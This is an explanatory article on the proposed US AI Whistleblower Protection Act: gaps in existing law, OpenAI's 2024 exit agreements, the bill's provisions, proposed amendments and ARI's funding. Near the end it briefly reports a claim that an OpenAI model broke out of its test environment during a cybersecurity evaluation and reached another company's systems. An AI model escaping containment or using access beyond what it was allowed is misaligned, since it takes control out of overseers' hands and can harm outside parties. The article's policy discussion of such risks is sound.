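# Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

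## Why AI workers had little federal protection before May 2025

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (the Act) is a bill in the US Congress that would bar employers from punishing workers who report certain dangers, legal violations or security lapses involving artificial intelligence. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 as S. 1792, and its House companion is H.R. 3460. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, has backed the bill since its introduction. As of December 2026, Congress had not passed it.

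### A patchwork of statutes

A whistleblower is someone inside an organization who reports wrongdoing there. Whistleblower laws make it illegal for the employer to retaliate by firing, demoting, threatening or blacklisting that person. A worker who suffers retaliation can usually sue or complain to a government agency, and may recover lost wages or get the old job back. But a report counts as a "protected disclosure" only if a law covers both its subject and the person who receives it. According to *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, these laws usually require a report to the authorities, not to the press. They also generally cover only certain industries or kinds of wrongdoing.

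No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes this default and some of the exceptions Congress has made, including laws for railroad workers, food-industry workers and anyone who files a workplace-safety complaint. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, enforces the anti-retaliation provisions of more than 20 such statutes. These cover aviation, pipelines, nuclear power, consumer products, tax and money laundering, among other subjects. None deals with AI as such, so a machine-learning engineer who reports a hazardous model has no statute comparable to the one protecting a railroad worker who reports a hazardous track.

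The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 comes closest in substance. It covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even when nobody has broken a law. But as *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out, it covers only government employees. A government scientist who tests a company's model could rely on it, but the company scientist who built the model could not.

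In the private sector, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people at publicly traded companies who report fraud. Congress passed it after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was not publicly traded in 2024. Even at a public company such as Google's parent, Alphabet, a worker would have to present an AI danger as some kind of fraud to be protected.

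That leaves state law, above all section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code. LawAI ranks it as the most important existing protection because most frontier AI developers have their headquarters in California. The law is strong in that it protects both public and private employees and covers reports made inside the company as well as to the government. Those reports can concern any federal, state or local law or regulation, but they must be about a violation.

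### A dangerous model that breaks no law

In a hypothetical example from LawAI, a company's own safety tests show that a new model, after a little jailbreaking (tricking it past its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. A researcher who worked on the tests reports the results to a federal agency, and the company fires the researcher.

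The Whistleblower Protection Act does not apply because the researcher works for a company, and Sarbanes-Oxley does not apply because the researcher reported a danger rather than fraud. California's statute applies only if the release violated a law or regulation, and in 2024 no federal statute set a safety standard for AI models.

The researcher might still have a claim. Courts in many states let workers sue when an employer fires them for a reason that violates a clear "public policy," and Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the labor-law blog OnLabor, thinks such a suit could succeed for someone who disclosed a serious AI risk. But the doctrine varies by state and depends on how the judge reads the facts, so even a good lawyer often cannot say in advance whether it will apply. A few states offer stronger protection. Illinois, for example, protects any employee who reports, in good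 faith, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, though its law is little help to someone who works in San Francisco.

Trade-secret law adds to the researcher's risk. The test results are probably confidential, and a person who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can face a lawsuit or even criminal charges. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or an attorney, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The researcher has no violation to allege, so this immunity appears not to apply either.

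The gap may be narrower than it appears. GAO notes that under the statutes OSHA enforces, workers generally need only a reasonable and honest belief that their employer broke the law, even if that belief turns out to be mistaken. Real cases are also rarely as clear as the bioweapon example. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a company that finds its model can plan devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to get around, and then publicly misrepresents the test results. Bullock and Arnold, who write for LawAI and favor the Act, allow that an enterprising prosecutor might make a charge stick after a disaster, but they consider the illegality highly uncertain. An employee would have to decide whether to risk their job before any disaster, without knowing whether the company's conduct was illegal.

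Congress had already passed laws protecting federal employees who report dangers and railroad workers who report "hazardous safety or security conditions," but it had never passed a similar law for AI workers.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Few people outside employment law paid attention to this until May 17, 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the papers that OpenAI gave departing employees. According to the passage reproduced in Willison (2024), they contained a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids sharing a company's information, and a non-disparagement agreement, which banned employees from criticizing the company for life. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach of it. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Gizmodo reported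 that some had only a week to decide.

NDAs are common in the technology industry and have an obvious purpose. The non-disparagement clause was stranger, since it would have stopped a former employee from criticizing OpenAI even using only publicly reported facts.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, resigned and refused to sign. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) put the equity at stake at about $2 million, Sayidali and colleagues at nearly $2 million, and Gantt at about $1.7 million. Kokotajlo did not forfeit it under the clause, because OpenAI backed down within a week.

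On May 18, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized on X. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as adding, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." That is somewhat hard to reconcile with the documents that Vox obtained. Gizmodo reported that Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed some of the papers containing the equity provisions, though their signatures do not prove that they read them.

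Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) cites a person familiar with a May 22 company meeting who said staff questioned Altman, Kwon and another executive there about the agreements. The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the language from its exit papers and, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), released past employees from their non-disparagement terms unless the promise was mutual. Kwon said the company was sorry for the distress it had caused.

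OpenAI retreated because of publicity, not because a court or regulator ordered it to, and the change bound no other company. Bullock and Arnold point out that the law that had let OpenAI propose such terms had not changed, so any other AI company remained free to try something similar. OpenAI also kept some leverage. Employees of private AI companies often depend on sales arranged by the company to turn their shares into money, and OpenAI's promise not to cancel someone's shares did not guarantee that the person could sell them.

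### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. TIME counted eleven current or former employees of OpenAI among the signatories and two from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee of either company to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. This is limited evidence that current employees were afraid to speak openly. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the most prominent researchers in the field, endorsed the letter.

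The signatories, who had worked at AI companies, argued that these companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. In their view, the companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and none to share it with anyone else. Until governments supervise the companies effectively, they argued, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements forbid those employees to speak, and ordinary whistleblower protections do not help because they "focus on illegal activity," while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. The bioweapon example shows the same gap.

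The signatories put their demands to the companies and did not ask Congress for a statute. They wanted AI companies to:

- stop making or enforcing agreements that bar risk-related criticism, and stop using equity to punish it;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- support a culture of open criticism, so long as trade secrets stay protected;
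- refrain from retaliating against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last demand is the most ambitious, since it would protect going to the public, which US whistleblower laws generally do not do.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers not to expect jaw-dropping allegations from the letter. In the press coverage that accompanied it, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories' contracts may well have forbidden them to say more, but outsiders can't easily tell whether someone is barred from speaking or has little to report. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems.

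### Grassley's questions to OpenAI

On July 1, 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the financial markets, about a formal complaint they had filed over the company's NDAs. Their complaint relied on securities law, although their underlying concern was AI safety. They argued that the agreements broke an SEC rule against impeding anyone who wants to report a securities violation to the agency. Grassley, whose office received a copy of the letter, said that OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

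A month later, on August 1, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman. He cited the SEC complaint, the "Right to Warn" letter and a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. Grassley asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive language from its agreements, and requested copies of the new versions. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023, how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities in that time, and whether OpenAI had allowed each disclosure. He set a deadline of August 15 for the response.

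OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the press the same day that company policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, and that OpenAI had voided non-disparagement provisions "for all current and former employees" in May. Altman posted much the same on X. Grassley's staff had already asked for the agreements twice in July, and a spokesperson for the senator said OpenAI had not yet handed them over, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

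Bourgeois's "all" was also too strong. A day earlier, Kwon had pledged in a letter to five other senators not to enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual (NDTV, 2024).

OpenAI later put its assurances in writing. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, even if the concern turns out to be unfounded, and states that the company does not stop people from reporting to the government. In a revised version, OpenAI (2026) lists agencies to which staff may report and describes an anonymous hotline that has run since April 2024. These commitments meet much of what the critics had asked for. But an employer can rewrite its own policy, and this one bars employees from disclosing trade secrets except where they have "the right to make protected disclosures." That exception depends partly on what the law protects, so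 it may not cover the researcher whose concern is about a dangerous but legal model.

### Why an unenforceable NDA can still silence people

Broad NDAs deter whistleblowers even though courts sometimes refuse to enforce them against genuine ones. The best recent explanation comes from GAO, which interviewed officials at four federal agencies and specialists at six organizations that deal with whistleblowing.

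Most of the specialists said that NDAs discourage reports when they are too restrictive or don't specify which reports they permit. A court will probably not enforce a very broad NDA, but the employee who signed it may not know that. Finding out can mean hiring a lawyer, and two specialists said that legal fees alone may deter people. Even if an employee learns that the NDA is probably void, the employer may still sue. Winning such a case is expensive, and some specialists thought that fear of an expensive lawsuit was enough to keep people quiet. One added that blacklisting, which can shut a person out of a whole field, does more harm than retaliation inside the company. That threat is presumably worse than usual in frontier AI, which has only a handful of leading employers.

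The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which pursues fraud and anticompetitive conduct, has said publicly that contract terms that impede its investigations are unenforceable. Yet its officials told GAO that some people had refused to cooperate, or had held back, because of an NDA. Some NDAs also require signers to tell the company about any contact with law enforcement, which gives the target of an investigation time to prepare its answers.

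GAO did not study AI companies, and it did not try to measure how many reports NDAs prevent, which would be very hard to do. One of the six organizations it interviewed, the Government Accountability Project, was also hardly neutral, having signed a letter supporting the Act along with ARI and 20 other groups, according to Grassley's office. But the FTC officials were describing their own investigations, and an NDA can deter any employee who is unsure of the law and fears the consequences of being wrong.

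Of the four agencies, only the SEC reported taking direct action against restrictive NDAs. In fiscal year 2024, it brought 11 cases against people and companies that had impeded whistleblowers, the most in any year since its program began in 2011. One of its past cases ended in an $18 million penalty. The rule behind those cases protects communication with the SEC about possible securities violations, so it does not cover an engineer who wants to tell the government that a model is dangerous.

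## What the bill would protect, and where its text falls short

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is ten pages long, and nearly half of it is definitions. Most of the rest closely follows the whistleblower section of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, in title 31 of the U.S. Code. This makes the bill easier to assess than most, because the Labor Department has already explained how it interprets nearly identical wording.

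### What a worker could report

The Act would protect reports about an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability." An AI violation can be any breach of federal law or regulation connected with the development, deployment or use of AI. It can also be a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. This danger clause would cover the researcher in LawAI's bioweapon example.

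The bill defines an AI security vulnerability narrowly, as a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI "by theft or other means." That would include a badly guarded server holding a leading model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but not a flaw that lets users trick the model into giving dangerous advice. A worker who wanted to report that kind of flaw would have to rely on the danger clause.

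The Act's definition of an employer includes any business that pays someone for work, not only AI companies, so it would also protect a bank employee who reports that a lending model breaks federal law. The Act excludes common products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, but this may not matter much because the bill separately defines AI to include "a set of techniques, including machine learning."

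The most detailed criticism of the text comes from people who want Congress to pass it. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) proposed amendments on behalf of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. They object to the words "failure to appropriately respond." The 1989 law for federal employees has no such condition, and courts have had three decades to interpret that law. Under the Act, a worker would also have to address the employer's response. They argue that nobody knows what counts as appropriate, and that a company could defeat a claim by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

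Gitau and colleagues overstate the problem somewhat when they write that the worker would have to establish that the response was inadequate. The Act also protects reports of conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" to be an AI violation, so a worker with good grounds to think the response inadequate would be protected even if a court later disagreed. The wording about the company's response does more harm when a report comes early. If an engineer discovers a danger on Monday and tells a manager on Tuesday, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so arguably there is no failure for the engineer to report. Deleting that wording, as Gitau and colleagues recommend, would protect the engineer.

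The best guide to "reasonably believes" is OSHA's *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act* (2025). Whistleblowers must actually believe that a violation occurred, and the belief must be reasonable for someone with the same training and experience who knows the same facts. This standard is stricter for experts, since a senior safety researcher can't rely on a misunderstanding that would be excusable in a new recruit.

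Luskin argues in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the Act should also cover a company's failure to follow its own safety protocols. As written, the Act covers such a failure only if it also breaks federal law or leaves a substantial danger without an adequate response.

### Who may report, and to whom

The Act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also report within the company to a supervisor or anyone they reasonably believe has authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. The Act would also protect people who testify or assist in an investigation. It would not expressly protect someone who helps a colleague make a report or who refuses an order to break the law, and Gitau and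 colleagues would add both protections.

They would also add state regulators to the list of recipients, but the list may already include them. The money-laundering statute protects reports to a "Federal regulatory or law enforcement agency," and the Act omits "Federal."

The bill would protect reporting only if it is a "lawful act," but would not extend the existing trade-secret immunity to reports of dangers that break no law. An employer could therefore argue that such a report was unlawful, and so unprotected, if it contained trade secrets. A court might well reject this argument because it would leave the danger clause with little effect, but adding one sentence to the bill could settle the question.

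### A claim from firing to verdict

Suppose the Act is in force and a company fires the researcher on March 1 for reporting the bioweapon results to a federal agency. Before going to court, the researcher must complain to the Labor Department, where OSHA handles such cases. The Act sets no deadline of its own for this complaint. It applies the "rules and procedures" that Congress wrote for airline workers in section 42121(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, which allow 90 days. The researcher would have until May 30.

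The 90-day limit almost certainly carries over. OSHA reads the money-laundering statute, which incorporates the same airline rules, this way. The antitrust whistleblower law also incorporates them but allows 180 days, according to OSHA (2023), and the Act contains no such extension. Three months is not long for someone who has just lost a job and may not have a lawyer. Gitau and colleagues discuss the much longer time limits for going to court but not this one, which workers seem more likely to miss. OSHA does make filing easy. It accepts oral complaints in any language, and the 90 days start only when the worker learns, or reasonably should have learned, of the employer's decision.

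The researcher must then show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the firing, meaning that it affected the decision, alone or with other factors. Suspicious timing can be enough to start an investigation. To win after a hearing, the researcher must prove that this connection is more likely than not, but not that the company intended to retaliate. The company can still win by showing, with "clear and convincing evidence," that it would have fired the researcher anyway. That standard is hard to meet, which makes these rules favorable to workers. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, as a California law does. The employer could rebut the presumption.

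OSHA has 60 days to investigate. If it finds reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated, it issues a preliminary order, which normally reinstates the worker immediately. The company then has 30 days to object and request a hearing before an administrative law judge. An objection suspends any payment but not the reinstatement. If a return to work seems unwise, OSHA can instead order the company to keep paying the worker.

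Gitau and colleagues ask Congress to add injunctions so that whistleblowers can keep their jobs while a case continues. The borrowed procedure already offers much of this, though only after OSHA has investigated. However, the U.S. Code lets the Labor Department and the worker sue to enforce orders "issued under paragraph (3)," which covers final orders, while preliminary orders come under paragraph (2). A company that ignored a preliminary order could therefore argue that no court had the power to enforce it.

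After a hearing, the department has 120 days to issue a final order. The periods of 60, 30 and 120 days add up to 210 days, not counting the hearing. But the Act lets a worker move the case to a federal district court if the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, unless the worker caused the delay in bad faith. In a contested case, the researcher could therefore often choose to go to court, where either side could have a jury. The bill applies the airline burdens of proof to Labor Department complaints but does not repeat them for lawsuits. A court would probably apply the same burdens, but a company could contest that.

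A worker who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include legal costs. The judge or the department can add "any other appropriate remedy."

No contract could waive or alter these rights, and the Act expressly rejects agreements that require arbitration before a worker seeks relief. The money-laundering statute goes a little further by making pre-dispute arbitration agreements invalid for claims under it, though the result is probably the same. The older statute also preserves a whistleblower's rights under state law. The Act has no such clause, but it has no clause overriding state law either, so a Californian would most likely keep any state claim.

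### The unclear deadline for going to court

The bill would bar suits filed "more than 6 years" after the retaliation "or" more than 3 years after the worker learned, or should have learned, the relevant facts. It would bar all suits after 10 years. The wording leaves unclear whether a worker must meet both the 6-year and 3-year limits or only one of them.

For someone who learns of the retaliation immediately, the earlier date gives three years to sue and the later date gives six. The gap is wider when the retaliation is hidden. Suppose a company secretly blacklists a former employee in January 2027, and the employee finds out in January 2035. If the earlier date applies, the right to sue expired in January 2033, two years before the employee found out. If the later date applies, the deadline would be January 2038, three years after discovery, but the 10-year cap moves it up to January 2037.

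The literal text favors the earlier date, because each limit separately forbids a lawsuit. But then no one could sue after six years, and the 10-year cap would have no effect. Courts try to avoid interpretations that make part of a statute pointless, which favors the later date. Gitau and colleagues interpret the bill that way, and the law firm Berger Montague (2018) took the same view of matching language in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law.

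Congress has written more clearly in other laws. The U.S. Code's *False claims procedure* (2023) has a similar set of limits followed by "whichever occurs last," and SCOTUSblog's *Expanding the time for private suits under the False Claims Act* describes a case in which those words controlled. Another section of the U.S. Code requires action "not later than the later of" two dates. An employer could argue that Congress left such words out of the Act on purpose, and adding them would end the dispute.

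For most workers, the 90-day limit would matter more, because nobody can reach court under the Act without first filing a Labor Department complaint.

### Five reports tested against the text

If an engineer told the FBI that a laboratory kept its newest model's weights on poorly secured servers, the Act would protect the report even if nothing had been stolen, because the lapse only has to be one that "could potentially allow" theft. A report about an older model would be harder to protect, because the definition requires AI that matches or exceeds the state of the art at the time. The engineer might have to argue instead that the company had failed to address a danger to national security.

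The Act would also protect a safety tester who finds that a model can plan devastating cyberattacks and writes to a senator after managers ignore the finding. It covers reports to any member of Congress, and because the managers did nothing, there would be no argument over whether their response was appropriate. However, the danger must be specific, and Bullock and Arnold expect that the Act will probably not cover fears of highly speculative future harms. That may exclude some of the long-term risks that most worry AI safety researchers.

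The Act would not protect the tester for giving the same facts to a newspaper. A tester who told both the senator and the newspaper could still lose the job if the company proved that it would have fired them for the newspaper disclosure alone. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure of unclassified information when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. They admit that US law has no precedent for letting employees go directly to the public. Bullock and Arnold defend limits on who can receive a report, because an overly broad law might let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors. The futility exception looks the most open to abuse, since it would depend on the worker's reasonable belief that official channels were useless.

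The Act would not protect an unpaid academic who tests a model at a company's invitation, because an "employer" must pay the worker. Sayidali and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the July critique, point out that a company can revoke such a tester's access when the results are inconvenient. Gitau and colleagues say a paid researcher at an independent testing organization would be unprotected against the AI company, which is probably right. But the testing organization could not fire the researcher for reporting the AI company, because the Act does not require the report to concern the worker's own employer. The remaining risk is that the AI company cuts off access. Reinstatement and back pay are poor remedies for that, so Congress would have to do more than widen the definition of who is covered.

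The last case is a worker who reports only a breach of state law, such as a violation of California's AI safety law, SB 53. In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a confidential portal (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). A state attorney general may well count as a permitted recipient under the Act, but the breach would be an AI violation only if it also broke federal law or involved a substantial danger. Gitau and colleagues would add state AI laws, though they concede that this creates doctrinal complications. The worker might have state protection instead, but that can be limited. According to Sayidali and colleagues, SB 53 protects reports of danger only when the possible harm is catastrophic, with over 50 people killed or injured or losses above $1 billion. Winshell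 (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible.

### How much a worker could recover

AI companies pay their staff largely in equity, which the Act does not mention. Gitau and colleagues cite median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. These figures are approximate because they come from self-reports on the pay website Levels.fyi.

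Suppose half of the $557,000 is equity, and an engineer spends a year out of work with no other income. The lost salary is $278,500. Doubling the back pay would give $557,000 if a court excluded equity and $1,114,000 if it included equity. Without equity, the doubling would only make up for the lost shares and add nothing for the retaliation. An engineer who found another job would get a smaller award, because OSHA takes interim earnings into account.

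Gitau and colleagues warn that a remedy might cover only 20–30% of the real loss. That could be true of an employee who lost a year's pay and roughly $2 million in shares (about what Kokotajlo stood to lose), but it doesn't follow from the lost pay alone.

It is uncertain whether a court would compensate a whistleblower for lost equity. OSHA's examples of back pay include bonuses, raises and contributions to profit-sharing plans, but not stock. A judge could still compensate for shares through damages or another "appropriate remedy," and Gitau and colleagues think the Act probably covers equity that has already vested. Unvested equity is more doubtful because courts often treat its value as speculative, and in *Shah v. Skillz* a California court held that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues would name equity in the back-pay clause, while Sayidali and colleagues would explicitly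 list taking back equity as a form of retaliation. Congress would need both changes because they address different losses.

Even the larger award might not deter a rich company. Gitau and colleagues note that a $600,000 payout is one ten-thousandth of the $6 billion that one company might spend on stock compensation in a year. They propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, or $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. They also propose prison terms for managers who willfully retaliate, of up to one year, or up to five if the worker had reported a substantial danger. These penalties would be a stronger deterrent but would make it harder to present the bill as a modest measure.

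The Act offers no financial reward for reporting, as Luskin notes. The money-laundering law pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties the government collects. That model would be hard to apply to a danger that breaks no law, because there would be no penalty to share.

### Visas and silencing agreements

Many AI researchers in the United States hold visas that depend on their employer. Gitau and colleagues argue that the Act doesn't adequately protect these workers, since losing the job can also mean losing the right to stay. A court might treat withdrawing sponsorship as retaliation, because the Act bars discrimination "in any other manner" in the terms of employment. But double back pay is little help to someone who has already had to leave the country. Under their proposed amendment, a worker who made a credible showing of retaliation could work and would be protected from removal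 for up to two years, with renewals while the case continued. This would probably help, though it would also bring immigration policy into an employment bill.

The Act's treatment of NDAs is a more basic weakness. Bullock and Arnold think the ban on waivers "clearly resolves" the problem, because a company could not use a contract to take away a worker's rights under the Act. Sayidali and colleagues reply that this helps only after someone has spoken up. A company could still ask employees to sign a frightening but unenforceable agreement, and GAO's interviews suggest such agreements keep people quiet.

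They, along with Gitau and colleagues, want a provision modeled on Rule 21F-17, the SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers. A company can break that rule without silencing anyone. The proposed version would forbid employers from imposing, maintaining or threatening to enforce any agreement that a worker could reasonably understand to restrict protected reports.

The Act forbids retaliation "because of" a protected report, but OpenAI threatened departing employees' equity if they refused to sign its 2024 exit papers, whether or not they had reported anything. Those employees might have no retaliation claim under the Act. A rule like the SEC's would make the agreement itself illegal, but someone would still have to enforce it. The SEC brings its own cases, whereas the Act relies on workers' complaints, and workers who believe an NDA binds them may never complain. The proposed fines would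 help because the Labor Department could impose them directly on the company.

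## Why ARI and others endorsed the bill, and how the industry responded

ARI endorsed the Act when senators introduced it in 2025, more than a year before Gitau and colleagues proposed their amendments. ARI's president also helps run a group that accepted $20 million from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models and one of the employers the Act would bind.

### Who runs ARI and who pays for it

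Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded ARI in late 2023. Carson is its president and Gastfriend its executive director. They describe its mission as helping policymakers protect the public from harm while still fostering innovation. ARI is a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that can lobby and does not have to name its donors.

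Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) names some of its donors in *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. They are three organizations (Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and Coefficient Giving) and several individuals, including both founders. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended a $3 million grant to ARI over two years as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. ARI says that it takes no money from for-profit corporations or foreign entities and that its donors have no say in how it operates.

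Critics of Open Philanthropy's AI grants include David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who has attacked them publicly. A spokesperson responded in Fortune (2025) that the organization supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and benefits.

The link to Anthropic is Carson, who co-founded Public First Action, a separate nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, and leads it with Chris Stewart, a Republican former congressman from Utah. The nonprofit funds super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaign ads. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reported that Anthropic was its only publicly disclosed donor and had barred it from using the money to influence federal elections. But the group had also passed at least $5.5 million from other donors to its super PACs,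 and it declined to discuss who those donors were. By the end of June it had raised $80 million, with nothing more from Anthropic, according to a source in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

Anthropic explained its gift by citing the "vast resources" on the other side. The largest opposing group is Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It had raised more than $125 million by February, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026).

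CIO Insider reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican running for governor, was one of the first politicians to benefit from Public First's television ads. She is also a cosponsor of the Act, though that does not show that the ads were related to it.

In September 2026, the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organizations that warn about AI's harms. ARI's stated policy on corporate money is a partial answer to that kind of charge. The group lists no AI company among its donors, and Anthropic's $20 million went to a different organization. But the policy does not cover Carson's other job, which readers may reasonably consider when judging whose interests he represents.

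The conflict of interest looks small for this bill. The Act would bind Anthropic as much as OpenAI, and it is hard to see what advantage Anthropic would gain from making its own employees harder to fire.

### ARI's argument

In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), published by Senator Chris Coons's office, Carson said that AI workers know firsthand about practices that may endanger public safety and national security, and that the Act would keep fear of retaliation from silencing them. A week later, MacKenzie's *Tech Policy, Civil Society Coalition Endorses AI Whistleblower Bill* quoted him calling whistleblowers an "early warning alarm system." He said that some technology companies might like to take the battery out, but that whistleblowers had already helped hold social media companies to account and would be just as vital for AI.

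Together the statements make an argument with three premises:

1. People who build AI learn about its dangers before the government does.
2. Fear of retaliation stops some of them from reporting what they know.
3. The Act would reduce that fear enough for more of them to report.

The evidence that insiders learn of dangers first is fairly good, since a company can study a model for months before anyone outside can use it. Bullock and Arnold list other ways for a government to learn of dangers, such as mandatory safety tests, audits and incident reports, but the United States had mostly not required them when they wrote in June 2025. They add that insiders remain useful even in heavily regulated industries. The SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since its award program began. According to Luskin, whistleblower tips accounted for about 70% of the civil money that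 the federal government recovered in fraud cases between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion.

These numbers show that insiders know things investigators don't. They are a poor guide to how many AI workers would come forward under the Act, because both programs pay for tips and the Act would not.

AI also differs from finance in that outsiders do much of the serious testing, as Sayidali and colleagues point out. Public cases in which an AI worker clearly foresaw a disaster and kept quiet are hard to find. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ask readers to suppose that an employee had foreseen this, but do not claim that anyone had.

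A coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) cites the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. The coalition wrote that OpenAI's systems had reportedly detected warning signs and that no employee would have had legal protection for reporting them externally. But automated detection does not show that any employee understood the danger and wanted to report it.

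Carson's comparison with social media supports his first premise more than his third. He named no one, but the best-known example is Frances Haugen, who gave internal Facebook documents to the SEC, Congress and the Wall Street Journal in 2021. She knew things that regulators did not. But much of the effect of her disclosures came from the newspaper stories, and the Act would not protect a worker who went to a newspaper.

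GAO's interviews suggest that fear keeps people quiet, as does the fact that six signers of the "Right to Warn" letter stayed anonymous, but neither proves it. Gantt cites an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic expressed worry about how their employers were developing AI. The survey shows that employees have concerns to report, but not that fear stops them from doing so.

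A more recent case is harder to interpret. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that everyone still at the company will have noticed. This could be true even if OpenAI's account is correct, because her former colleagues may be unable to check it.

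The third premise is the weakest. If the executive's warnings fell within the Act's terms, it would have given her a forum for her case, which would be better than relying on the company's account. But that would come after she had lost her job, and workers who fear losing their equity or believe that an NDA binds them might still say nothing.

Bullock and Arnold think a ban on retaliation would also be a "strong social signal" that the government values whistleblowers. Luskin suggests that attention to the bill could by itself ease workers' fears and teach them what rights they already have. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured either among AI workers.

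Even after a warning, officials may have no power to stop the release of a dangerous but legal model. Congress could still hold a hearing or write a law, which seems to be much of what the sponsors want. Coons said he had long worried about how much more technology companies know about their products' risks than regulators and the public do. ARI's argument therefore shows that the Act would improve on current law, but Carson went too far in saying it would make sure that warnings come through "loud and clear."

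### The other endorsers

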